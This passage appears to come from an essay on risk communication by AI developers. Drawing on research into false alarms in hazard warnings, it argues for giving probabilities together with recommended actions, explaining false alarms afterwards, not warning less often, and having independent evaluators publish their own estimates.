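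### Lessons for issuing warnings

The best-supported lesson is to give a probability together with a recommended action. A developer could write "we put the chance of a serious attack within two years at 10 percent, and advise hospitals to install these updates now". The number protects the developer's credibility if no attack comes, and the advice helps readers who might otherwise ignore a 10 percent risk. Developers should be careful with comparisons such as "six times the usual risk", because LeClerc cites evidence that they can make people take more precautions than the danger warrants.

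Explaining afterwards why the event did not come is sensible, but the evidence for it is thinner. LeClerc cites a study in which people who could recognise the cause of a false alarm tended to tolerate it better, and Breznitz devoted a chapter to attempts to restore credibility in this way. But when LeClerc told students in advance how the aid calculated its advice, or why following it would be better in the long run, neither their trust nor their decisions improved. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* likewise found little evidence that an explanation could replace the numbers.

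A useful explanation of a false alarm would identify whether people prevented the event, the model was less capable than feared, or the deadline was too early. OpenAI gave some of this information in its last report on GPT-2. Trainor and colleagues note that the National Weather Service has no official way of telling the public that a warning was a false alarm, or why.

Warning less often is a poor remedy for false alarms. Simmons and Sutter estimated that false alarms and shorter warning times affected casualties about equally, so forecasters could not save lives by accepting more of one to reduce the other. According to Lim and colleagues, Ripberger's survey found that both missed events and false alarms lowered trust. A developer that stayed silent to protect its reputation could damage it more the first time one of its models did serious harm without warning.

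Developers could also let someone else issue the warning. If the independent evaluators to whom Amodei and Altman promised access in September published their own probabilities, the public would hear about the danger from people who don't sell the models. The hazard studies did not test that arrangement, but Ripberger found that trust in the source predicts whether people say they will act, which is a good reason to try it.
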